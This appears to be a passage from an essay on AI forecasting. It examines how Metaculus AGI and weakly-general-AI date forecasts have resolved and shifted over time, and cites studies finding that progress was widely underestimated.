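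One review looked at 41 date questions about AI, of which seven had resolved. Six of those resolved earlier than forecast, five of them before the forecast's lower quartile. This is partly a selection effect, since events that will happen late can't have resolved yet. But *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found a similar pattern. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasts of capabilities over 18 months aren't forecasts of AGI, so this is weak evidence that the Metaculus dates are too late.

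The general AI date has also moved a great deal, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. By October it was November 2030. A coherent forecaster can change their mind by that much, but can't expect in advance to keep changing it in the same direction. The median has also moved later, from 28 June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to 30 July 2043 in September, a shift of seven years in about two months. A ten-month mismatch with the gap question is small by comparison.

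The median date for weakly general AI has been steadier. It was October 2027 in late 2024 and again a year later, June 2028 in June 2026, and September 2027 by October 2026. Over those two years, the median time remaining fell from three years to less than one.
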